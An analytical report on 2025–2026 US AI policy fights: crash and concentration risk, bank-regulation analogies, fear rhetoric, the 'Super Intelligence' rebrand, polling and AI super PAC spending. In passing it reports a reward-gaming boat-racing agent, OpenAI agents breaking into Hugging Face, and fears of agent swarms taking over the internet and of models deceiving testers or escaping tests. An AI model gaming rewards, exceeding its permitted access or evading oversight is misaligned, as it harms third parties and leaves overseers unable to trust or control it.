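Letting AI companies fail could leave the industry more concentrated, a risk Sacks did not mention. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style crash could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and in the early 1870s it took up nearly 5% of the economy, according to Fortune (2026). Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had financed much of the expansion, collapsed in 1873. About a quarter of all railroads went bankrupt, and a similar share did after the panic of 1893, according to the investment firm Alhambra Partners. J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganized bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled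 two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

That history fits Wheeler's warning, but the seven groups came thirty years after the first crash, and the crashes were not the only cause. FedFin describes how Morgan also arranged a truce among railroads that had been fighting for territory. Some railroads would probably have combined without a crash, because two competing lines between the same towns can easily bankrupt each other.

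Bankrupt AI companies would also leave their buyers less of lasting value than bankrupt railroads did. Tracks last for decades, while an AI chip may be out of date within a few years. The power connections, buildings and engineers would keep their value longer than the chips. Some likely buyers could be short of money themselves, since the companies that have guaranteed the most data centers would be paying on those guarantees. Microsoft or Google could still afford far more than a lab that depends on its next round of funding.

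The effects of the telecom crash were more mixed. Within a few years, SBC had bought AT&T and Verizon had bought the former WorldCom, so the industry became more concentrated. But the fiber-optic cable laid during the boom became very cheap, which helped new internet companies. Cheap computing power after an AI crash could help start-ups in the same way if its new owners had to compete for customers. Open-weight models would also remain available if their developers failed, because nobody can buy up the copies that people have already downloaded.

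An exception in antitrust law makes Wheeler's warning more serious. A company may defend an otherwise illegal merger by showing that the company it is buying is failing, is unlikely to recover in bankruptcy and has no other suitable buyer. In a crash, several labs might meet those conditions at once. The government also helped arrange such mergers in 2008, when JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual and became much larger. Officials who want to avoid repeating this could look for buyers outside the top few companies before a crisis.

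Ramzanali has two more ambitious ideas. Congress could turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud, which would give small labs and universities a supplier that doesn't compete with them. It could also separate the companies that develop AI from the ones that own data centers, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. This would reduce circular investment, but a lab that lost its rich parent company might be more likely to fail.

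### What bank regulation could offer

Eight US banks face extra rules because their failure could spread through the world's financial system. They must pay for more of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under the rules in force in 2025, each needed capital of at least 4.5% of its risk-adjusted assets, plus a buffer of at least 2.5% and a surcharge of at least 1%. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, that is

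$1 trillion × (4.5% + 2.5% + 1%) = $80 billion.

The Fed also runs a yearly stress test to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. The biggest banks must file plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could fail without a bailout or a panic.

Congress would have to change the law before regulators could put an AI lab such as OpenAI under Federal Reserve supervision. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the treasury secretary, can place a company other than a bank under that supervision only if about 85% of its revenue or assets comes from finance. Some of the tools would still be useful if regulators applied them to the right companies.

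| Tool | Possible use for AI | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | Make banks and insurers hold more against risky AI loans | Well for lenders, badly for labs, which hold no deposits |
| Stress tests | Test lenders against a crash in AI stocks and data center values | Well, because the Fed already tests the large banks |
| Failure plans | Require labs to plan how banks and hospitals would keep their service | Well for labs with many critical customers |
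| Inspection of suppliers | Examine AI companies that do work for banks | Partly possible under a 1962 law |

Failure plans could have a use in AI that they don't have in banking, which is to keep dangerous models secure during a bankruptcy. When a company goes bankrupt, the court normally tries to get a good price for its property, and a frontier lab's most valuable property may be a model that can break into computer systems. Export controls might keep a Chinese buyer out, but they wouldn't stop an American buyer with poor security. A plan could settle in advance who would guard the model's weights, who could buy them and how the safety staff would be paid.

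The European Union has gone further in inspecting suppliers. In November 2025 its financial regulators named 19 technology companies as critical to banks and insurers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and placed them under direct oversight. The designation covers the services these companies provide to financial firms, so regulators did not have to decide whether Google as a whole was too big to fail.

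### Does the label promise a rescue?

If the government officially lists a company as one that must not collapse, investors may expect the government to rescue it. Lenders would then charge it lower interest than its smaller rivals. A rate half a percentage point lower would save it $250 million a year on $50 billion of debt. The company would also have less reason to be careful. In 1984, after the government rescued the bank Continental Illinois, a senior regulator told Congress in effect that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Investors bid up those banks' shares in response.

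But companies have fought to get off such lists. The insurer MetLife sued after the oversight council designated it in 2014, and a judge overturned the decision in 2016. GE Capital, General Electric's finance business, sold most of its operations and persuaded the council to lift its designation. For both companies, the costs of supervision probably outweighed any savings on borrowing, which suggests that designation benefits the largest companies only if the rules that come with it are weak. Leaving a company off the list doesn't remove the expectation of a rescue, since the government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, before any such list existed.

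For AI, rules that apply to an activity would avoid most of the problem. If regulators made every company report its data center guarantees in a standard form, the rule would cover Oracle and a small developer alike, and investors could not infer from it which of them the government would save.

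## How does each side use fear?

Every camp in the US debate over AI warns of a disaster, whether it is losing control of AI, losing to China, monopoly, mass unemployment or an overbearing government. People who share a fear can still want opposite policies. For example, the White House and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both warn about China, but the White House uses the warning to argue against slowing down, while Amodei uses it to argue for tighter limits on chip sales.

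### Five fears and the policies attached to them

Researchers at the AI labs give some of the starkest warnings about losing control of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Researchers like them want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

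Some politicians have taken up the same fear. Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat and former White House chief of staff, compared AI development to driving on a wet, winding road "with the headlights off" and blamed Trump for it (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Bernie Sanders went further in early December 2026, calling AI a "national emergency" and asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

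Officials who oppose a slowdown warn about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warns about China, but to argue against selling it advanced chips. He told an audience in January that letting Nvidia do so was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

A frightening analogy can easily justify stricter rules than its author wants. Thompson asked why private companies may build AI at all if it resembles a nuclear weapon, since US law forbids them to build the bomb. Clark answered that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons. That description is better, but it weakens Amodei's nuclear comparison, because most of what the factory makes is harmless.

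Fear of monopoly crosses party lines. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an antitrust exemption. Sacks, the Trump adviser, told the labs to stop asking for one "so you can form a cartel". But Hawley wants mandatory federal testing of models, while Sacks sees the labs' requests for regulation as part of the same scheme. Amodei has a similar fear. In a January essay, according to Axios, he ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments because they could use their products to "brainwash" users. He wanted much more scrutiny of how AI companies are run, including his own.

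Amodei also predicted in that essay that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Clark has used the fear of unemployment to argue for a modest rule requiring AI companies to share economic data. Sanders's proposed public fund would pay dividends that could help people who lost their jobs. Safety testing does little about this fear, because a model that passes every test for hacking and weapons can still replace accountants.

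Opponents of regulation warn about an overbearing state. Sacks calls a federal AI agency a "DMV for AI", and Vice President JD Vance said companies "begging the government to regulate them" reminded him of a Trojan horse. Both use this fear to argue for fewer or more cautious rules. Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, also wanted officials to go to court before blocking a release.

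### The Clark–Sacks exchange, October 2025

Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic who runs its policy work, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but he argued that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

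Clark's speech also gave specific examples. One was an AI agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to get a high score in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to crash into the same barrel repeatedly, catching fire each time, because that earned more points than finishing the race. Clark thinks developers still have this problem when they train a chatbot to be helpful, since they can only reward an approximation of what they want. He also pointed to test results in which Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed aware of being a tool, and to AI systems that were writing useful parts of their successors' code.

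The main policy he asked for was transparency. He said people who worried about AI systems with the wrong goals should "force us to publish details on this".

The next day Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

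Sacks's accusation combines the claims that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, that it does so to get regulation, and that the regulation would hurt start-ups. He did not dispute the boat example, the test results or the code in either sentence. He might be right about Anthropic's strategy and wrong about the danger, or the reverse.

The speech gives only limited support to the charge of regulatory capture. A duty to publish test results would apply to Anthropic and reveal its problems to its rivals. The best support for Sacks's suspicion is Clark's prediction that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and his advice to have policy ideas ready. But advocates of every kind prepare for a crisis, including those who want to stop AI bailouts, and Clark did not ask anyone to cause or invent one.

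The claim about the states is easier to check. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Anthropic called the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt" and endorsed California's SB 53 after the moratorium failed. The company therefore had some influence on one important law. But officials from both parties also fought the moratorium, so calling Anthropic "principally responsible" greatly overstates its role.

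A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them bought its models. The exemption is a good answer to the charge. The point about customers is only half an answer, because a company can want many start-ups to buy its models and very few to train competing ones.

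Others argued about whether Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, an investor, defended the company. Albergotti (2025) drew on years of covering corporate spin to conclude, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. He's probably right, but they could be sincere and still be mistaken about AI.

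The break-in at Hugging Face nine months later supported part of Clark's warning, because it was much closer to his burning boat than to his clothes on a chair. It doesn't show that AI is a "creature" in any deeper sense, and Clark had said his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

### Trump's "SICK conspiracy", September 2026

By the second week of September 2026, the heads of several labs were issuing warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then published his essay on pacing, in which he worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should slow, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

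Trump answered on 14 September in several social media posts. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote, adding that only China was happy about it. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Stan (2026) reported in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* that in another post he called the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he also phoned into a technology conference that day and told the crowd that "the robots will not be taking over".

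The policy behind these posts was to keep building. Trump called AI the "Golden Goose", and Boak notes that it had produced a large share of the economic growth in his second term. Vance told reporters the same morning, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything." He then gave them a reason for fear by warning that the country was in an AI arms race with China.

Trump's remark about China rests on who would benefit from an American slowdown. China might well welcome one, but that doesn't show whether AI agents are dangerous, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of China's interests. Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, but his ally Elon Musk was among the technology leaders asking for more oversight.

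Trump tried to cast doubt on the labs by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But if the rules could bankrupt the labs, they were asking for something against their own interest, which is a reason to take their warnings more seriously. Sacks and Vance suspect instead that the labs expect to profit from regulation, and the administration can't consistently use both arguments against the same rule.

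Sacks has also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded movement that he says includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast cohosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election. Reporters could check these claims about funding and coordination, but even if they are true, the campaign could still be right, and the White House also coordinates its messages.

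Fifteen days after his posts, Trump signed the voluntary safety accord, which is partly consistent with what he had written. He had dismissed the idea that AI would destroy humanity, while the accord deals with nearer problems such as models that hack other companies. He had also objected to regulation, and the accord is not a law. But it conflicts with his statement that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. Even on 14 September he had boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger was invented.

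### Why the government says "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order requiring the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. He had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025. He considered "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, ran an online poll on 19 September 2026 and announced his choice at the United Nations three days later (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

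The order covers websites, reports, letters and other documents that are not laws. It defines Super Intelligence as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. That would include a spam filter. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, or until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

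Trump justified the change by writing in the order that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". He has also said that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the name as part of an effort by politicians and executives to counter the public backlash against AI and data centers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has started calling data centers "super intelligence factories".

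Critics object to the new name for different reasons. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, thinks it will backfire because "super" sounds more worrisome than "artificial", according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026). The historian Ronald Kline objects that the phrase means exceeding human intelligence, not just simulating it. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, worries less about fear than about overrating the technology, arguing that people already put too much emphasis on the intelligence of these systems and too little on the artifice.

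The name also makes it harder to talk about loss of control. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way when he warned that people might not keep control of something a thousand times smarter than they are. The government uses the word so broadly that, by its definition, Sanders's call to ban superintelligence would cover spam filters. A carefully written bill can avoid this confusion by defining its terms, but voters who hear the word on the news don't have a definition to rely on.

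Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, says Congress will reserve the term "Super Intelligence" for systems that have reached superintelligence or are close to it. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Even federal agencies have been inconsistent. Giella found that six of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their names.

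Companies can use either term, though Trump said in October that he would consider anyone who refused to use the new one an "ENEMY". Musk said he would rename his AI business SpaceXSI. An industry lobbyist expected most companies to say "super intelligence" to the administration and otherwise avoid the argument.

### The slowdown lawsuit

The subscribers who sued four AI companies on 18 September allege that an agreement to slow down would make the chatbots they subscribe to worth less. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, gave a more alarming reason in public, saying that AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

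Rowley and Amodei begin with the same fear but reach opposite conclusions. Amodei thinks competition pushes labs to move too fast, so they should coordinate. Rowley thinks coordination would let labs set weak rules for themselves. The plaintiffs add in their complaint that an agreement would replace "individual accountability" with collective restraint. For example, the labs could adopt a common test that was too easy, and each could then use it as an excuse to do nothing more.

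But Rowley needs to show that an agreement would be more dangerous than the race it replaced, and his statement doesn't do so. A weak common test might still be safer than no test, and a lab could do more than the agreement required. His warning is also hard to reconcile with the damages his clients want. They say they lost value because AI improved too slowly, but if AI could soon kill everyone, slower improvement might be worth that loss.

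On the best reading of their position, the plaintiffs think the government should set the pace of AI development. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, or to any lab slowing down on its own. This view is reasonable, and many antitrust experts share it. The argument is about who should decide, and it would be just as strong if nobody had mentioned extinction.

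Rowley also has an interest in the outcome, since lawyers who win class actions usually collect a share of the money. Anyone who checks Amodei's claims because he has a stake in Anthropic has a similar reason to check Rowley's.

### What a motive can and can't show

The argument that Amodei profits from fear, so the danger must be exaggerated, is the most common one in these exchanges. A motive matters when people have to take a speaker's word for something. Suppose that a neutral expert would issue a warning 90% of the time if a danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should then multiply the odds that the danger is real by

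90% ÷ 10% = 9.

A company that profits from fear might issue the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Its warning should multiply the odds by only

90% ÷ 60% = 1.5.

A listener who thought there was a 10% chance the danger was real should raise that to 50% after hearing the expert, but only to about 14% after hearing the company. These percentages are invented to illustrate how a speaker's motive makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. The motive hardly matters once outsiders can inspect the facts themselves, as they could with the Hugging Face break-in.

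People who play down the danger of AI also have interests at stake. Huang sells chips to companies that would buy fewer in a slowdown, Sacks invests in AI, and Trump had an election to win while the AI boom was lifting the economy. Their claims that the danger is exaggerated are therefore weak evidence too, though their interests aren't a reason to believe the opposite.

It is also hard to tell whether a lab gains more from raising fear or from calming it. Sacks thinks labs benefit from fear because it brings rules that protect them. Amodei argues that the "literally trillions of dollars per year" in AI tempt leaders to play down the risk. Stocks slipped on the Monday after his essay as investors considered a slower buildout, so alarm can cost the industry money. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, says technology companies often send one message to the public and pay lobbyists to do the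 opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states. Sacks's theory and Bores's cannot both explain the same company's position on the same bill, because a lab that warned in order to get strict rules would not also fight them.

In a Washington Examiner column, Eric Miller questions Amodei's motives, but he also argues that chip controls led Beijing to spend billions of dollars on its own chip industry and created a fiercer competitor. Economists can test that second argument by looking at Chinese chip production, and Amodei's shares in Anthropic have no bearing on the result.

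In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson relies more on ties between people, listing links between Anthropic's investors, safety nonprofits and Coxon. Such links are good reason to ask whether an evaluator is independent, but they don't show that its test results are wrong. His better point is that Amodei proposes audits in his essay but leaves out product liability, which would make a company pay when its product causes harm. At the end Erickson reveals that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column and called the campaign regulatory capture. Claude's verdict adds nothing to his case, since a chatbot asked to look for connections will usually find a pattern.

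### Which warnings can anyone check?

| Claim | Speaker | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6–12 months | Amodei, September 2026 | Tests on simulated networks, by September 2027 |
| AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in 1–5 years | Amodei, January 2026 | Employment data up to January 2031, if someone first defines "disrupt" |
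| China will do nothing to stand in the way of AI | Trump, September 2026 | Chinese laws and official statements |
| AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | Hubinger, September 2026 | None that would settle it |
| "The robots will not be taking over" | Trump, September 2026 | None in advance |
| If China pulls ahead, "nothing else matters" | Bessent, September 2026 | None, because it is a judgment about priorities |

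Trump's claim about China looks doubtful. He wrote that Xi Jinping had "just announced" this policy but, as Stan points out, did not say where Xi had announced it. Seven weeks later, China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and new safety standards. Trump also claimed that Google was building in Finland because American permits were too difficult. Google had announced a €13 billion investment there, but Trump cited no company statement about permits.

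Hubinger's estimate is much harder to test, even after the decade is over. Suppose that he says 10% and a skeptic says 0.1%. If humanity survives, the skeptic will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9% and Hubinger 90%. Ten safe years would therefore favor the skeptic by a factor of only

99.9% ÷ 90% = 1.11.

That is very weak evidence, and if Hubinger's fear came true, no one would be alive to collect better evidence. The claim is still meaningful, but people have to judge it by the steps that would lead to that outcome, such as whether models deceive their testers or escape from their test environments. Trump's confidence that robots will not take over needs the same kind of support.

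### Who has changed position

Clark, once a technology journalist with a skeptical temperament, says he became a convert after a decade of watching more computing power produce surprising new abilities. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, but in 2026 he asked for a slower pace, citing the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors. Both men gave reasons that other people can examine. The attack is Amodei's stronger reason because it was a single public event, while outsiders rely largely on the labs to learn how much AI speeds up their research.

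OpenAI has also changed its position. It opposed California's strictest safety bill in 2024, then asked Congress for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Altman's stated reason is that abilities must not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". A good test of how much the company's position has changed would be whether it supports a strict audit bill when one comes up for a vote.

Vance has moved in the other direction, at least in tone. In October 2025 Amodei quoted him approvingly for saying that AI would probably both help and hurt people. By September 2026 Vance was telling Americans not to be scared, and citing the race with China and his suspicion of the labs as reasons to be cautious about regulation.

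Trump's position is harder to follow. At the signing of the accord he praised the companies' "self-policing". That explains why he preferred the accord to a law, but not why he now thought AI needed guardrails beyond a strong president. On 4 December he again defended the name "super intelligence", but added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

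## Does fear of AI change opinions and votes?

Most Americans wanted the government to regulate AI before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from September 2025 in which 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Verasight's results are dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported the attack, so neither majority was a reaction to it.

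Support for regulation has grown a little since then. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The year's frightening events may have changed some minds, though such a small difference between two polls could have other causes.

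### Concern by party

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

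Party differences are smaller on AI than on many other issues. The table also includes a May 2026 Fox News poll and an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 citizens, which asked employed respondents about their jobs.

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Would keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 79% | Public Citizen, from Gallup |
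| Would put protecting the public interest first | 83% | 82% | 77% | Fox News |
| Worry about losing their job or hours to AI | 50% | 41% | 32% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The parties disagree more about who should make the rules. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Democrats are more supportive of regulation, but Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February 2026 that they had become more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

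### Would Americans accept a slower pace than China's?

Most registered voters choose caution over speed on AI when pollsters make them pick. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025)). The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a blunter question in April 2026. A majority still chose stricter regulation when the question said that China might take the lead, according to Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

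Still, in the AP-NORC poll, which let people rate each goal separately, slightly under half considered competing with China extremely or very important. Many people apparently want both to compete with China and to have safety rules, and they pick the rules if they can't have both.

It is also unclear what Americans think they would give up by choosing stricter rules. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that they were three times as likely to say China was ahead in AI as to say the United States was, though many weren't sure. Tests of publicly available models point to an American lead of three to eight months, but people who believe that lead is already gone would not expect to lose it by choosing stricter rules.

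### When the question changes the answer

Just before the midterms, 3% of voters in an NBC News poll named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. In exit polls a few days later, a majority said data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites both results. The NBC poll allowed only one answer, so voters had to choose between data centers and every other issue, including the cost of living. The exit polls asked about data centers directly, and voters could call several issues major factors. A politician could therefore cite accurate figures to argue either that voters care about data centers or that they don't.

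The alternative a pollster offers can matter as much as the wording. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Only 21% preferred a ban on more powerful AI systems when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, but 63% preferred a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*). Quoting the 63% as support for a ban would be misleading, since most respondents preferred safety standards when that was an option.

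### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Polls can't show whether frightening messages change minds, because people who already worry about AI may also pay more attention to warnings. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments online for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants in total. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits.

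The researchers found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased software, which concerned them much more to begin with. This contradicts the common complaint they wanted to test, that talk of human extinction makes people forget present harms. People seem to add new fears about AI to their existing ones instead of replacing them, which fits the AP-NORC finding that about equally large majorities want protection for workers and human control of AI.

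But reading a few headlines in a survey only loosely resembles a political campaign, in which voters hear warnings and rebuttals for months. Concern that rises after a headline may also fade before election day. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test the argument that regulation would let China win, and the China polls can't substitute for such a test. To measure the argument's effect on opinion, a pollster would have to mention China to a randomly chosen half of the sample and not to the rest.

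### Who paid for the election campaigns

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent most of the AI money in the 2026 campaign. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national law. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

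Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic, and Dario Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave much more to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because money for educating the public can free other donations for campaigns. Outsiders can't easily check this because Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

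The amount Leading the Future raised is also unclear. The network announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Two months later, the campaign finance group OpenSecrets had counted just over $75 million in federal filings, according to KERA News (2026). The higher figure may include pledges, or money held by affiliates that don't report to federal election officials. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

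AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Most of the money went to primaries, where the two networks spent $50.7 million. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a nonprofit campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI.

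### What the advertisements talked about

Many of the advertisements hardly mentioned AI. In Texas, a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an ad promoting Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune (2026)). Its closest reference to AI was praise for his support of technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won his primary. In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups backed Democrats with ads and fliers that seldom mentioned either industry, and their candidates often lost (Fortune (2026)).

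The committees probably chose whatever messages they thought would win each primary, which makes sense for a donor who wants a friendly legislator. But Republicans who voted for a "MAGA warrior" were not endorsing a national AI law, so we can learn little from the results about voters' views on AI.

A committee can also gain influence by frightening politicians instead of voters. Before the vote in New York, the researcher Molly White told NPR that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). If so, counting wins and losses understates the spending's influence, since election results don't show when a legislator drops a bill because of the Bores race.

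### The Bores race

Alex Bores, the state legislator who cosponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. A week before the June primary, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Public First's total eventually reached about $15 million. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) gives a figure of nearly $19 million from three committees. The difference may be the $3.5 million that Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged separately.

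By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this one candidate, or

$21.3 million ÷ $50.7 million ≈ 42%

of everything they spent on primaries. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher.

The result is a poor test of whether voters want AI regulation because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the issue could choose either man. Bores lost even though the committees that supported him outspent the one that opposed him by nearly two to one, which shows that a large advantage in AI money doesn't guarantee a victory. His opponents can't be sure that they changed the result, because nobody knows how he would have done without any of the ads. Bores thought that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

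### What the midterms do and don't show

On 3 November, the side that wanted to restrict data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The pollster Alex Lundry used a longer list in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) and counted 46 wins in 47 contests, with 73% of about 260,000 votes.

One might object that a measure usually reaches the ballot in a town where people are already angry. But the Annenberg survey had found earlier in the year that, nationally, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them. Leaving out people who were neutral, the opponents' share was

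49% ÷ (49% + 21%) = 70%,

which is close to the 73% in Lundry's count. The towns that voted may not have been very unusual.

These votes are much weaker evidence about frontier AI. Someone can oppose a data center because of electricity bills or water use and have no opinion on whether a model could help design a pathogen. Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living and that data centers were a visible part of it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at a *Newsweek* event after the election, thought broader anxiety about AI also influenced how people saw data centers. Both could be right, but a zoning vote doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

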